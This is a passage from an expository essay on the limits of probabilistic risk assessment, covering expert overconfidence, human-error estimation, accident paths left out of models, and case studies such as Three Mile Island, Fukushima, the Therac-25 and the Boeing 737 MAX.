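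In a model of a whole plant, the effect may be tiny. Choi tested a reactor model with 24,083 combinations of failures that lead to core damage, of which 3,641 contained parts with a shared rate. Accounting for the shared rates raised the core damage frequency from 1.093 to 1.103 per million years, or about 1 percent. When Choi ran the simulation 100 times, with 100,000 samples each, the results ranged from 1.07 to 1.14 per million years, so the noise was larger than the correction.

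Physical common causes can make the correction for an uncertain failure rate small. With a mean failure rate of 0.001 and a beta factor of 0.05, shared causes account for 50 double failures per million demands. This term is proportional to the failure rate, so uncertainty about the rate doesn't change the term's mean. At an error factor of 10, the expected number of double failures from separate causes rises from 0.9 to 6.4 per million, but the total rises by only 11 percent. In a model with no common causes, the same uncertainty would multiply the result by seven.

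Whether two pumps share a failure rate depends on what the range represents. Parry (1981), in *Comments on "WASH-1400"*, a letter to a nuclear engineering journal, pointed out that the Reactor Safety Study's ranges mixed ignorance of a single true value with real differences between plants or components. If the range reflects ignorance of a single value or differences between plants, two pumps at the same plant share a rate. But if individual pumps vary at random around a known average, one pump's failure is no evidence about the other, and the analyst can safely multiply the means. G. S. Lellouche, whose paper Parry was criticizing, agreed that the ranges mixed the two and that this made the study's results hard to interpret, but thought that plants were probably less diverse than Parry believed.

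### Experts checked against known answers

Psychologists and risk analysts have often used questions with known answers to test whether people's ranges are wide enough. *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques* (Winkler, Hora and Baca, 1992), a survey for the NRC, describes a test by Roger Cooke, a specialist in expert judgment. Cooke asked ten space experts eight questions each about the reliability of space systems, using data they could not have seen. Each answer included a range meant to contain the true value 90 percent of the time. Of the 80 ranges, 35 missed the true value, compared with about eight expected from well-calibrated experts.

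A rough calculation connects this result with the error factors above. If the medians were right and the distributions log-normal, ranges that catch 56 percent of true values instead of 90 percent are too narrow by a factor of about 2.1 on a logarithmic scale, so an error factor of 3 should have been 3<sup>2.1</sup>, or about 10. The medians may also have been wrong, and ten people answering the same eight questions do not amount to 80 independent trials. Still, the calculation suggests that an expert's overconfidence could realistically be as large as the gap between the two columns of the table.

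Asking people for more extreme limits does little to stop their ranges from missing the true answer. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked one group for ranges that should miss the true answer to almanac questions 2 percent of the time, and the ranges missed 46 percent of the time. A second group's ranges should have missed only 0.2 percent of the time but missed 40 percent. Feedback helped other groups more, reducing their misses from 34 to 19 percent, still far too many. Physicists also set ranges that are too narrow for their own measurements. In one set of 27 published values for a physical constant, 11 percent of the ranges missed the true value when only 2 percent should have.

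Specialists in closely related subjects can differ in how well calibrated they are. Cooke also tested 11 experts on how material disperses in the atmosphere, and 37 percent of the true values fell outside their 90 percent ranges. But three of four experts on how the material settles out were well calibrated.

Repair times provide a test closer to PRA practice, because a plant's chance of losing a system depends partly on how long its parts are out of service. In 1987 Ali Mosleh and colleagues compared experts' estimates of mean repair times at nuclear plants with the plants' operating histories. Eleven of the 12 estimates were within a factor of four of the recorded means, and nine were too high, which would make a PRA pessimistic. But the experts underestimated how much the mean varied from one plant or component to another. They did better than the engineers in a 1970 study, who considerably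 underestimated how long generators took to repair.

Martz (1984) reports in *On Broadening Failure Rate Distributions in PRA Uncertainty Analyses* that by the early 1980s several reactor PRAs had widened the Reactor Safety Study's failure-rate distributions, partly to compensate for bias in the expert estimates behind them. Martz proposed estimating the spread between experts statistically instead.

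Winkler and colleagues found that the best-calibrated people were those who often make the same kind of forecast and soon learn the result. In 17,514 forecasts by professional forecasters in Chicago, rain or snow fell almost exactly as often as they predicted. In another study, forecasters gave distributions for the next few days' temperature and rainfall. The true values should have fallen outside their ranges 2 percent of the time but did so 30 percent of the time, about as often as for laypeople answering almanac questions. Knowing a lot about the weather was apparently not enough without practice at the particular task.

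Lewis and colleagues' defense of expert probabilities should be read with this in mind. They compared experienced engineers to the people who set racetrack odds, which match the results very well over the long run. They also stressed that in Rasmussen's study, experts had supplied probabilities for individual steps, many of them events they knew well, and nobody had simply guessed the probability of a core melt. They expected very large errors only where there was no experience, as with a rupture of the reactor's pressure vessel. They were also not very worried about the log-normal curves, even though some of the data did not look log-normal and a few curves had every data point on one side.

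Breaking a disaster into steps helps engineers estimate its probability only to the extent that people have seen those steps fail. The argument for doing so is convincing for pumps that fail every few years. The comparison with racetrack bettors is generous to other forecasters, because bettors see the result within minutes and lose money when they are wrong. An engineer who estimates how often a valve fails during an accident may retire without learning whether the estimate was right.

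One remedy is to test the experts first and give more weight to those who do well. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared ways of combining expert estimates across 49 studies. Compared with an equal-weighted combination of the experts' medians, combining their whole distributions reduced the prediction error by 58 percent when the experts were weighted by performance, and by 29 percent when they were weighted equally. Half of the improvement therefore came from using the whole distributions instead of only the medians.

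### Eight teams and one feedwater system

The spread between separate analyses of the same system gives another measure of uncertainty. In a European benchmark exercise that Aniello Amendola reported in 1986, eight teams estimated the probability that a large French reactor's backup feedwater system would fail. Winkler and colleagues give the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest at each stage:

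| Stage of the exercise | Highest estimate ÷ lowest |
|---|---|
| First evaluation by each team | 25 |
| After comparing qualitative analyses, but with separate fault trees | 36 |
| Common fault tree, separate data | 9 |
| Common fault tree, common data | Nearly 1 |

A ratio of 25 between the teams' estimates is a factor of 5 on either side of the middle. The Reactor Safety Study gave the same uncertainty for the probability of a core melt, but these teams were analyzing only a single system. The ratio rose after they discussed the problem.

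Winkler and colleagues cite the exercise as evidence that how analysts break down a problem strongly affects their answer. Sharing a fault tree did reduce the ratio fourfold, but more of the disagreement was about data. Teams working from the same tree still chose failure rates different enough to change the result by a factor of nine. Once they shared both the tree and the data, only the arithmetic was left, and they agreed on it.

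The exercise never compared the estimates with the system's actual failures, so the final agreement is no evidence of accuracy. If only one team had done the analysis, it would have published one of the eight original estimates, with a range that reflected its own data and fault tree. A reader could not have known that another competent team's estimate was 25 times higher or lower.

### Human error

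Human error is harder to estimate than most equipment failures. People make routine maintenance mistakes often enough to count, but few operators have faced a serious accident. The standard source of numbers is a handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann of Sandia National Laboratories wrote for the NRC in 1983. In their method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), the analyst divides a task into small actions, looks up a basic error probability for each, and adjusts it for conditions such as stress. For example, the handbook gives a probability of 0.003, with an error factor of 3, for skipping an item in a long written procedure that has boxes to check off.

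A person who makes one mistake is more likely to make the next one, and a colleague who checks the work may assume it is right. THERP allows for this with five levels of dependence. For each level, the table gives the probability of the second error once the first has occurred, where N is the probability of the second error on its own. It also gives the probability of both errors when each has a basic probability of 0.003.

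| Dependence | Probability of second error | With N = 0.003 | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.003 | 1 in 110,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.053 | 1 in 6,300 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.15 | 1 in 2,300 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.50 | 1 in 660 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 in 330 |

Moving from zero to low dependence makes the double error 18 times more likely, a much larger change than doubling or halving the basic figure would make. Yet the analyst chooses the level by judgment, and Swain and Guttmann also used judgment to set the fractions behind the formulas. The formulas do provide some protection against absurdly small products, because an analyst who admits any dependence must give the second error a chance of at least 1 in 20, however reliable the people are.

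In a British test published in 1997, Barry Kirwan and colleagues had 30 assessors estimate error probabilities for 30 tasks with known error rates. A third of the assessors used THERP, and the rest used one of two British methods. About 72 percent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value, which is good enough to separate error-prone tasks from reliable ones. The other estimates were off by more than a factor of ten.

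Later researchers used simulators. In the International HRA (human reliability analysis) Empirical Study, teams of analysts predicted how 14 crews would handle simulated emergencies at the Halden research center in Norway. In a follow-up study in the United States, teams that applied the same method to the same events could still produce substantially different probabilities. Fourteen crews are also too few to check a small probability, because even if all of them succeed at a task, the true chance of failure could be as high as 19 percent. THERP works best for steps that people omit or do incorrectly in a known procedure, and it can't assign a probability to a harmful action that the analyst left out of the tree.

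### When errors cancel and when they compound

Multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms, so in a chained estimate (the product of the probabilities of successive stages) the errors also add on a logarithmic scale. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and they partly cancel. For k steps with the same error factor,

independent errors: overall error factor = EF<sup>√k</sup>

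fully shared errors: overall error factor = EF<sup>k</sup>

If four steps each have an error factor of 3, their product has an error factor of 9 when the errors are independent and 81 when they are fully correlated. Errors in the same direction do not cancel, so if each of the four probabilities is estimated at half its true value, the product is one-sixteenth of its true value.

Regulatory habits can also lead to overestimates of risk. Rasmussen's team "smoothed" its results by adding to the probability of each category of radioactive release 10 percent of the probability of the categories on either side. For the least likely releases, this addition was much larger than the original estimate. Lewis and colleagues considered the procedure simply wrong, though its overall effect was modest, and remarked that there would have been an outcry if it had lowered the estimated risk. An error like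 this can offset an underestimate elsewhere in the same PRA only by chance.

There is often reason to doubt that the errors in different steps are independent. One expert may estimate several steps and be overconfident about all of them, or one database may supply the probabilities for a whole tree. Incentives can also bias every step in the same direction, as some suspect happened with NASA managers' figures for the Space Shuttle. Adding more steps makes the estimate look more thorough, but it also gives a shared bias more probabilities to distort.

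OR gates are less sensitive than AND gates to an error in a single probability. If ten equally likely failures can each cause an accident, setting the probability of one at half its true value lowers the total by 5 percent, whereas the same mistake in an AND gate halves the result. But when one failure accounts for nearly all of the total, an error in its probability changes the total by almost the same proportion.

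The size of a probability estimate also limits how far it can be too low. Because no probability exceeds 1, an estimate of 0.5 for a step can be too low by at most a factor of 2, while an estimate of 0.001 can be too low by a factor of 1,000. Splitting a small probability into many moderate ones doesn't prevent large underestimates. Ten steps at 0.5 each multiply to about 0.001, and if all ten were certain to happen, that product would also be too low by a factor of about 1,000.

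## Accident paths left out of the model

The errors described so far affect numbers already in the tree. An analyst can get all of those numbers right and still underestimate the risk by leaving out whole accident paths. Completeness is the extent to which a model includes the paths that matter.

Take the two-pump plant again, which with a beta factor of 0.05 loses cooling about once in 200,000 years. Suppose that once in 5,000 years a storm knocks out the plant's normal cooling and also floods the room where both pumps stand. The true frequency is then

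0.000005 + 0.0002 = 0.000205 per year

or about once in 4,900 years, some 40 times the estimate. Better data on the pumps would not reveal the mistake, and neither would a better beta factor.

If the modeled frequencies are correct and the analyst has not ignored ways of rescuing the plant, the sum of those frequencies is a lower bound on the true frequency, so it cannot show that the plant is safe. To say that the plant loses cooling only once in 200,000 years, the analyst must also believe that the paths left out of the model are, together, much rarer than that, and no calculation in the PRA supports this belief.

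Analysts can easily overlook this step when the scenarios are detailed, because every added condition makes a scenario less likely. A fire that starts at night in the cable room while the smoke detector is out for repair is much less likely than a fire somewhere in the plant. An analyst who works through five such scenarios and estimates a probability of one in 10 million for each has learned only that those five are improbable, and the plant may have thousands of others.

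The lower the calculated accident frequency, the more its accuracy depends on the model including every accident path. A missing path with a frequency of one in 100,000 per year would add a fifth to the Reactor Safety Study's core-melt rate of one in 20,000 per year. The same path would raise an estimate of one in 10 million per year about a hundredfold.

### The car that will not start

People are poor at noticing what is missing from a fault tree. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published a series of experiments with a tree for a car that will not start. The full tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and vandalism, and a seventh branch for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. In the main comparison,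 93 participants saw the full tree, and two groups of 29 and 26 saw versions without three of the first six branches.

Anyone who noticed the gap should have added the missing share to "all other problems". The last column of the table shows how large that branch should have been, based on the answers of people who saw the full tree.

| Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
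|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |

In the first shortened tree, the missing branches accounted for 39 percent of failures, but participants moved only about 6 points into the catch-all branch. They spread the rest over the branches they could still see. Experienced car mechanics also failed to allow for most of what was missing. In another experiment, people considered a branch more important when it was presented as two separate branches.

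The effect may be partly reasonable. Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in 1988 that people broaden the remaining categories to fit the causes they have in mind, so someone who sees no ignition branch might count a bad spark plug as an engine problem. This seems plausible for car parts, which overlap in most drivers' minds, but less so for vandalism, which doesn't clearly belong with the battery or the fuel lines.

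The participants also had an advantage over the reader of a PRA, because their tree had a branch for everything else and they knew that the shares had to add up to 100 percent. A PRA usually has no such branch, which amounts to giving any accident path left out a probability of zero.

### Showing that the omissions are small

Lewis and colleagues considered it "conceptually impossible" for a fault tree or event tree to be complete in a mathematical sense. They thought analysts should instead be able to show with reasonable assurance that they have left out only small contributions. For the Reactor Safety Study they called a contribution significant if it would change the overall risk by a factor of two or more.

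A rough estimate can show whether the accident sequences that Rasmussen's team discarded as too unlikely add up to much. The team said they did not, and the reviewers had no reason to doubt this, though they had not checked it independently. The reviewers were less willing to accept that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed almost nothing.

The reviewers also considered accidents that combine failures from several event trees and have no single initiating cause. The team had found some of these. Once an analyst writes one down, it looks like any other tree, but thinking of it is difficult, and no procedure guarantees that an analyst will.

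The reviewers used the operating record to check for paths that nobody had thought of. Nobody had found a new sequence since 1975 that would double or triple the study's estimate. American reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years, and the estimated core-melt rate was below the upper limit set by this experience by less than a factor of 100. If the team had missed important paths, precursors might be expected to start appearing. The reviewers wrote that any such events, apart from possibly Browns Ferry, "have so far escaped recognition".

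Some of the group concluded that unidentified paths might raise the risk by a small factor, but not by a factor of ten or more. Others kept worrying that something would turn up. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever justify high confidence that a core melt was much less likely than experience alone could show. The review appeared in September 1978, six months before the next core melt.

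### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure in its cooling system, as intended. The valve then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close it, so the operators believed it was shut. Water escaped through the valve for more than two hours.

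The emergency pumps started automatically and began replacing the lost water, but the operators cut the flow back sharply, and about half the core melted. Their gauge showed a high water level in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the system's pressure, and they feared overfilling it. The level was high because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the tank.

Much of this was familiar from the Reactor Safety Study, whose event trees for upsets included a relief valve failing to reclose. Lewis and colleagues had reminded the NRC that the study found operating upsets, small leaks and human error to be important contributors to risk, and had complained that the agency's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this. An accident that began with an upset, continued as a small leak and became severe through human error was therefore consistent with the study's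 findings.

Rasmussen's study left out the way the accident got past the emergency cooling. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) attributes the melt mainly to inadequate diagnostic equipment in the control room. Rasmussen's team had not included this problem when it estimated the chance that a core would go without emergency cooling water.

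The difference between errors of omission and errors of commission helps explain the gap. An error of omission is a skipped step, and an analyst can find such errors by reading the procedure and asking what happens if an operator leaves out each line. An error of commission is a wrong or extra action, such as turning down pumps that are working properly. There are far more of these to consider, and Benjamin and colleagues note that PRAs usually leave them out because nobody anticipates them.

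Suppose that emergency pumps fail once in 1,000 demands, and that misleading gauges would lead one crew in 50 to turn the pumps down. The core then lacks cooling in 0.001 + 0.02 = 0.021 of accidents that require the pumps, 21 times the figure for equipment failure alone. A fault tree that covers only the equipment would give 0.001, even with perfect data on the pumps.

In September 1977, a year before Lewis and colleagues finished their review, the kind of precursor they were waiting for occurred at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant from the same vendor. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water because the level in the pressurizer was high. The reactor was at only 9 percent power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The people relying on the operating record had not recognized this event as a warning.

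### Chernobyl

On April 26, 1986, operators at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether the turbine, as it slowed down, could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over. For the test they disconnected the emergency cooling system and blocked some of the signals that would have shut the reactor down. When the reactor's power fell too low, they withdrew most of the control rods to raise it. Near the end of the test they pressed the shutdown button, and a power surge destroyed the reactor.

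Benjamin and colleagues attributed the accident to errors of commission that existing risk analyses did not cover. When staff deliberately switch off safeguards for a single test, the probability that all of them are unavailable is 1, so multiplying small failure probabilities doesn't work.

Their explanation gives too little weight to the reactor's design. In 1992 an International Atomic Energy Agency advisory group revised its earlier account, which had mostly blamed the operators, and gave the design a larger role. In this type of reactor, extra steam in the core raised the power. The control rods also had graphite sections that could briefly increase the reaction as the rods began to enter from their fully withdrawn position. Engineers had observed this effect in 1983 at Ignalina, a plant of the same type in Lithuania.

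An event tree usually has two outcomes at the branch for shutdown: the rods stop the reaction or they fail to. At Chernobyl, there was a third outcome, in which the attempt to shut down the reactor increased its power. An analyst who had not heard about the Ignalina tests would have had little reason to include that outcome.

Chernobyl is weak evidence about the accuracy of PRAs, since Soviet designers had not used the method for its type of reactor, the RBMK. The first full PRA of an RBMK, at Ignalina, dates from the 1990s. But the accident followed a kind of path that Western PRAs of the time would probably have left out.

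### Fukushima

The hazard at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan was better known. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's six reactors off from the grid, and the diesel generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the site to a height of 14 to 15 meters above sea level. It disabled 12 of the 13 diesel generators, along with much of the switchgear and many of the batteries. Three reactors melted down.

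The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had revised its estimate of the largest likely tsunami several times. The original design assumed 3.1 meters, and a 2002 reassessment raised this to 5.7 meters. In 2008, a trial calculation based on a government panel's view of where large earthquakes could occur gave heights of up to 15.7 meters. TEPCO treated the result as tentative and asked a civil engineering society to study the method before changing the plant's defenses.

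In a 2006 paper, TEPCO engineers also estimated the chance that a tsunami would exceed the plant's design height. On their most conservative assumptions, it was roughly 10 percent in 50 years, or about one in 500 per year. The company's PRAs covered failures that started inside the plant and gave core damage frequencies below one in a million per reactor-year.

Nobody seems to have put the two figures together, though the arithmetic is short. Most tsunamis just above the design height would have reached only the pumps near the shore, since the main reactor buildings stood on ground 10 meters above the sea. Suppose that only one in 100 of them would have led to core damage:

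1/500 × 1/100 = 0.00002 per year

This is at least 20 times the PRA's estimate for everything it covered. The factor of one in 100 is an assumption, and the 10 percent was a pessimistic figure. But even if either were several times too high, the tsunami would still account for most of the risk.

Benjamin and colleagues classify Fukushima as a known risk. They acknowledge that others would call it underappreciated, but argue that a single accident cannot rule out bad luck with an extremely rare event. Their classification fairly describes what engineers knew. However, omitting a known accident path lowers the calculated core damage frequency as much as omitting an unknown one.

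A PRA of a single reactor would also have overestimated the backup available. TEPCO's plans for severe accidents included drawing electricity from a neighbouring reactor, which is a good backup when one reactor is in trouble but not when a flood has hit them all. At Fukushima Daini, a nearby plant flooded by the same tsunami, one of four external power lines survived. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) credits that line and outstanding work by the staff with preventing core damage there.

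There had been a warning here too, at the Blayais plant in France. In December 1999 a storm drove water over the dikes and flooded parts of the plant, while high winds disrupted its connections to the grid. The event combined two natural hazards and affected several reactors, but risk analysts were slow to recognize its importance. Wheatley and colleagues say that all the major reactor accidents had forerunners.

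### How many precursors the models lacked

In 1979 the NRC set up a program to analyze precursors with the methods of the Reactor Safety Study, as Lewis and colleagues had recommended. Its analysts take a real event, treat the equipment failures that occurred as given, and calculate the chance that the rest of the plant's defenses would also have failed. According to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the program's early standard event trees could not properly represent some events, so analysts had to build new ones.

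The same work gives a rough measure of how complete PRAs are, since analysts can check whether the plant's PRA included each event before it happened. Hunter and Marksberry (2004), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, found that about 20 percent of US precursors in fiscal years 1994 to 2002 involved a starting fault or type of failure that the plant's PRA did not explicitly model.

Their list has 16 entries, and several are hard to imagine in advance. At Wolf Creek in Kansas, a slush called frazil ice blocked the screens on the water intake and disabled half of an emergency water system while a backup pump was also unavailable. At LaSalle in Illinois, workers injected concrete sealant into a water tunnel and fouled the cooling systems. At Callaway in Missouri, a floating bladder inside a water tank deteriorated, and the debris could have disabled every backup feedwater pump.

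Other entries look more like oversights. At Point Beach in Wisconsin, a loss of compressed air would have closed certain valves, which could have destroyed all the backup feedwater pumps. The alternative way of cooling the core also depended on compressed air. Hunter and Marksberry put the added chance of core damage at 7 in 10,000 for each of the two reactors. An analyst could have found this path by tracing the air lines.

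A count of events may understate how much the missing paths matter. The NRC calls an event a precursor if it carries at least a one-in-a-million chance of core damage, and a significant precursor if the chance is at least one in 1,000. Only three events in those nine years were significant precursors, and two of them were missing from the plants' PRAs. One was a loss of reactor water at Wolf Creek in 1994, with a 3 in 1,000 chance of core damage. The other was a set of problems at Davis-Besse in 2002, including corrosion of the reactor vessel's lid, with a preliminary estimate of 6 in 1,000. Three events are too few to support a percentage, but they suggest that the missing paths made up more than a fifth of the risk.

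Hunter and Marksberry caution that these events do not necessarily need to be modeled explicitly. A PRA that includes a general probability of losing all the feedwater pumps to a shared cause may already account for a disintegrating bladder, even though nobody anticipated that failure, but the probability may be too low.

Wheatley and colleagues give a higher figure for a later period, reporting that the NRC's models did not capture 30 percent of US precursors between 2000 and 2010. They cite the NRC's *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* (2010), a staff paper for the agency's commissioners. The 30 percent must be a share of all precursors, most of which were far less serious than those the NRC classes as significant. Significant precursors were too rare to produce such a percentage. According to the NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*,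 which covers events up to 2013, the last one was in fiscal 2002.

There is also some doubt about whose models had the gaps. For their earlier count, from the same series of staff reports, Hunter and Marksberry compared each event with the PRA of the plant where it happened, not with an NRC model. If the 2010 paper followed the same practice, the 30 percent also refers to the plants' own PRAs. The rise from 20 to 30 percent is not good evidence that the models were getting worse, since the two periods overlap and a few events could account for much of the difference.

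A later check by NRC staff used a different benchmark, the professional standard for PRAs. The staff reviewed a year's precursors and found none that indicated an inadequacy in the practice the standard describes. Individual models can still have gaps, because an analyst who follows a requirement to consider blocked water intakes, for example, may not think of slush as a cause.

### Adding fires, floods and neighboring reactors

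The Browns Ferry fire led to a method for analyzing fires whose main elements are still in use, and Fukushima prompted analysts to reexamine earthquakes, floods and accidents at several reactors at once. Wheatley and colleagues, one of whom works at the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland, list the starting faults in that plant's PRA:

| Starting fault | Number modeled |
|---|---|
| Leaks and pipe breaks | 67 |
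| Operating upsets and special faults | 48 |
| Fires inside the plant | 66 |
| Floods inside the plant | 25 |
| Earthquakes | 26 |
| Wind, tornadoes, aircraft, lightning and others | 14 |

More than half of the 246 on the list are fires, floods and other hazards that the Reactor Safety Study treated briefly or not at all. The list also includes a solar storm and a blocked water intake.

In 2015 all of the NRC's own plant models covered faults that start inside a reactor running at power, but the agency was still extending them to cover fires, earthquakes and high winds. A more ambitious NRC project models an entire site with two reactors, including the spent fuel in pools and dry casks, all internal and external hazards, and periods when the reactors are shut down. The agency's previous studies of this depth, by then more than 30 years old, had not considered shutdown periods or accidents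 involving more than one reactor.

Multi-reactor accidents remain difficult to model. A standard PRA of one reactor follows an accident only until the containment fails, but later events can affect neighboring reactors. At Fukushima, the explosion at Unit 1 damaged cables that workers had just laid to restore power to Unit 2. As of 2026, analysts had no established method for calculating the probability of such effects. They had also done little to model how a mistake at one reactor makes mistakes at another more likely, and almost nothing to model this for new designs in which operators run several small reactors from one control room.

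New precursors still provide material for testing the models. US plants submitted 165 event reports in 2024, of which 24 remained for analysis after initial screening (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

Adding paths makes a model larger and harder to check. The Leibstadt PRA has 4,260 fault trees, 21,730 basic events and more than 10,000 pages of documentation. Wheatley and colleagues say that only highly specialized experts can attempt to fully understand models like this. A plant engineer who knows that a valve closes when the compressed air fails may never find the page where that valve should appear.

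## Design errors and software faults given failure rates

A design error is harder to handle in a fault tree than a missing accident path, which an analyst can add once it is discovered. Even an analyst who suspects a design error has no good probability to enter for it.

Parts wear out at different times, but a design mistake is present in every copy from the first day. It does no harm until certain conditions arise, and then every copy that meets those conditions fails, so replacing a failed copy with a spare of the same design does not help.

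Software is the purest case. In 1993 two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, pointed out that a program does not break or wear out. It is either correct or incorrect, and only the inputs vary. If a fraction p of inputs triggers a mistake, and K inputs arrive each hour, then over t hours

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>Kt</sup>

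This formula resembles the one for a pump, but p depends on the program's surroundings as well as on the program. Suppose a controller handles ten inputs a second and gets one in a billion wrong, so that it fails about once every three years. If engineers install it in a machine where an input it gets wrong occurs every hour, the same program fails every hour. A second computer running a copy of the program gives no protection because both fail together, so the beta factor, used earlier for common-cause failures, is 1.

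### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it massively overdosed six people, as Leveson recounts in *Medical Devices*.

AECL's safety analysis of the Therac-25 used a fault tree that gave the event "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of about 10<sup>−11</sup> (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). If that is the probability per treatment, a machine treating one patient a minute, day and night, would make this error about once in 190,000 years.

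Much of the Therac-25's software came from two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20. According to Computing Cases' *System Safety*, the analysts assumed its design was sound because it had run for years without detected errors. The tiny probability therefore seems to have covered only hardware faults in the computer. But years of safe operation on the Therac-20 had tested the software together with separate hardware interlocks, which stopped the beam when the software set the machine up wrongly. The Therac-25 relied on software for much of that protection.

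One of the faults appeared only when an operator corrected a mistaken entry within about eight seconds. Most beginners could not type that fast, so the machine became more dangerous as its operators gained experience. A constant failure rate cannot represent a risk that grows in this way.

After the accidents, AECL produced a new analysis that gave every software event a "generic failure rate" of 10<sup>−4</sup> per hour. If the earlier figure was also an hourly rate, the two differ by a factor of ten million. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, compares using this rate to assigning the same probability to every possible failure of a car. Many of the fault trees included a computer malfunction, so their results depended on this one number. However, the sidebar credits the trees with showing which combinations of failures could hurt a patient, a step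 that requires no software failure rate.

AECL also hired a consultant to read the code. The consultant found no path by which the software would select the wrong energy, but the code was too complex for the inspection to give much confidence. AECL therefore added interlocks that worked independently of the computer. It also added a circuit that stopped the beam after a single pulse if it detected too much radiation, whatever the cause.

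### The Boeing 787 battery

Failure rates can also mislead when engineers apply them to a different use of the same hardware. The Boeing 787 has two large lithium-ion batteries with eight cells each. Boeing estimated that a cell would vent, releasing gas or smoke, about once in 10 million flight hours. On January 7, 2013, a battery caught fire in a 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, another failed during a flight in Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. By then the fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014).

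At Boeing's estimated rate, 52,000 hours should have produced 0.005 events, and the chance of two or more was about 1 in 74,000. The observed rate of one event per 26,000 hours is 385 times the estimate. That ratio is somewhat inflated because the count stops just after the second failure. The Japan Transport Safety Board later counted three cases of overheating cells in under 250,000 flight hours, a rate still at least 120 times the estimate.

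The estimate came from about 14,000 similar cells that the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had sold for industrial use, none of which had failed. If each cell had run for a year, they would have totaled about 120 million hours of operation. Zero failures in that time would give 95 percent confidence that a cell fails less than once in 40 million hours, and a battery of eight cells less than once in 5 million. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed that the method was consistent with industry practice, but it found no documented comparison between the conditions those cells had experienced and the conditions on an airliner. In tests after the fire, drawing the maximum current from the battery heated part of a cell to an unsafe temperature, which the battery's monitoring system did not detect.

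The assessment also underestimated the consequences of a failed cell. Boeing identified overcharging as the only possible cause of a fire and required the design to make overcharging rarer than once in a billion flight hours. It assumed that a short circuit inside one cell would not spread to the others. The main evidence was a 2006 test in which GS Yuasa drove a nail through one cell of a development battery, and the neighboring cells warmed up but did not vent. That battery was below its maximum operating temperature and was not electrically grounded, although it would be on the aircraft. In Boston, all eight cells overheated. When Japanese investigators ran nail tests on three batteries, the failure spread in the two grounded batteries but not in the ungrounded one.

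### The pilots in the 737 MAX assessment

Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as leaving out a situation the program needs to handle, rather than from coding errors like those in the Therac-25. In such cases the program does what its designers asked, so even a perfect estimate of its coding errors would not help predict the accident.

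The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push its nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. A high reading from either of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors could activate it. If the pilots corrected the movement and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

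Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not, and classified the hazard as "major". This category covers reduced control or extra work for the crew, and ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". In 2019 the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* listed four assumptions that Boeing had used:

- Pilots would readily recognize the movement and could counter it with the normal controls.
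- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorized.

These were consistent with Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. Boeing also had pilots try the failure in a simulator. But the engineers simulated only the tail's movement, not the faulty sensor that might cause it. On a real flight, the faulty sensor would also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

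A sensor fault of this kind occurred on three flights. On the first, a Lion Air crew used the cutout switches to turn off the electric control of the tail and landed safely. The next day, October 29, 2018, a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew used the same switches, but their aircraft was already badly out of trim. It crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

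The assumptions about pilots also determined how strict the safety requirement was. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor gives a false high reading once in 100,000 flight hours. If every crew copes, the fault adds to their workload and the hazard is "major". If one crew in a hundred loses control, there is a crash every 10 million hours, a hundred times more often than the usual limit for a catastrophic failure. Three encounters are too few to estimate how often crews fail, but two of the three ended in crashes, which is hard to reconcile with a rate near zero.

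### Twenty-seven versions of one program

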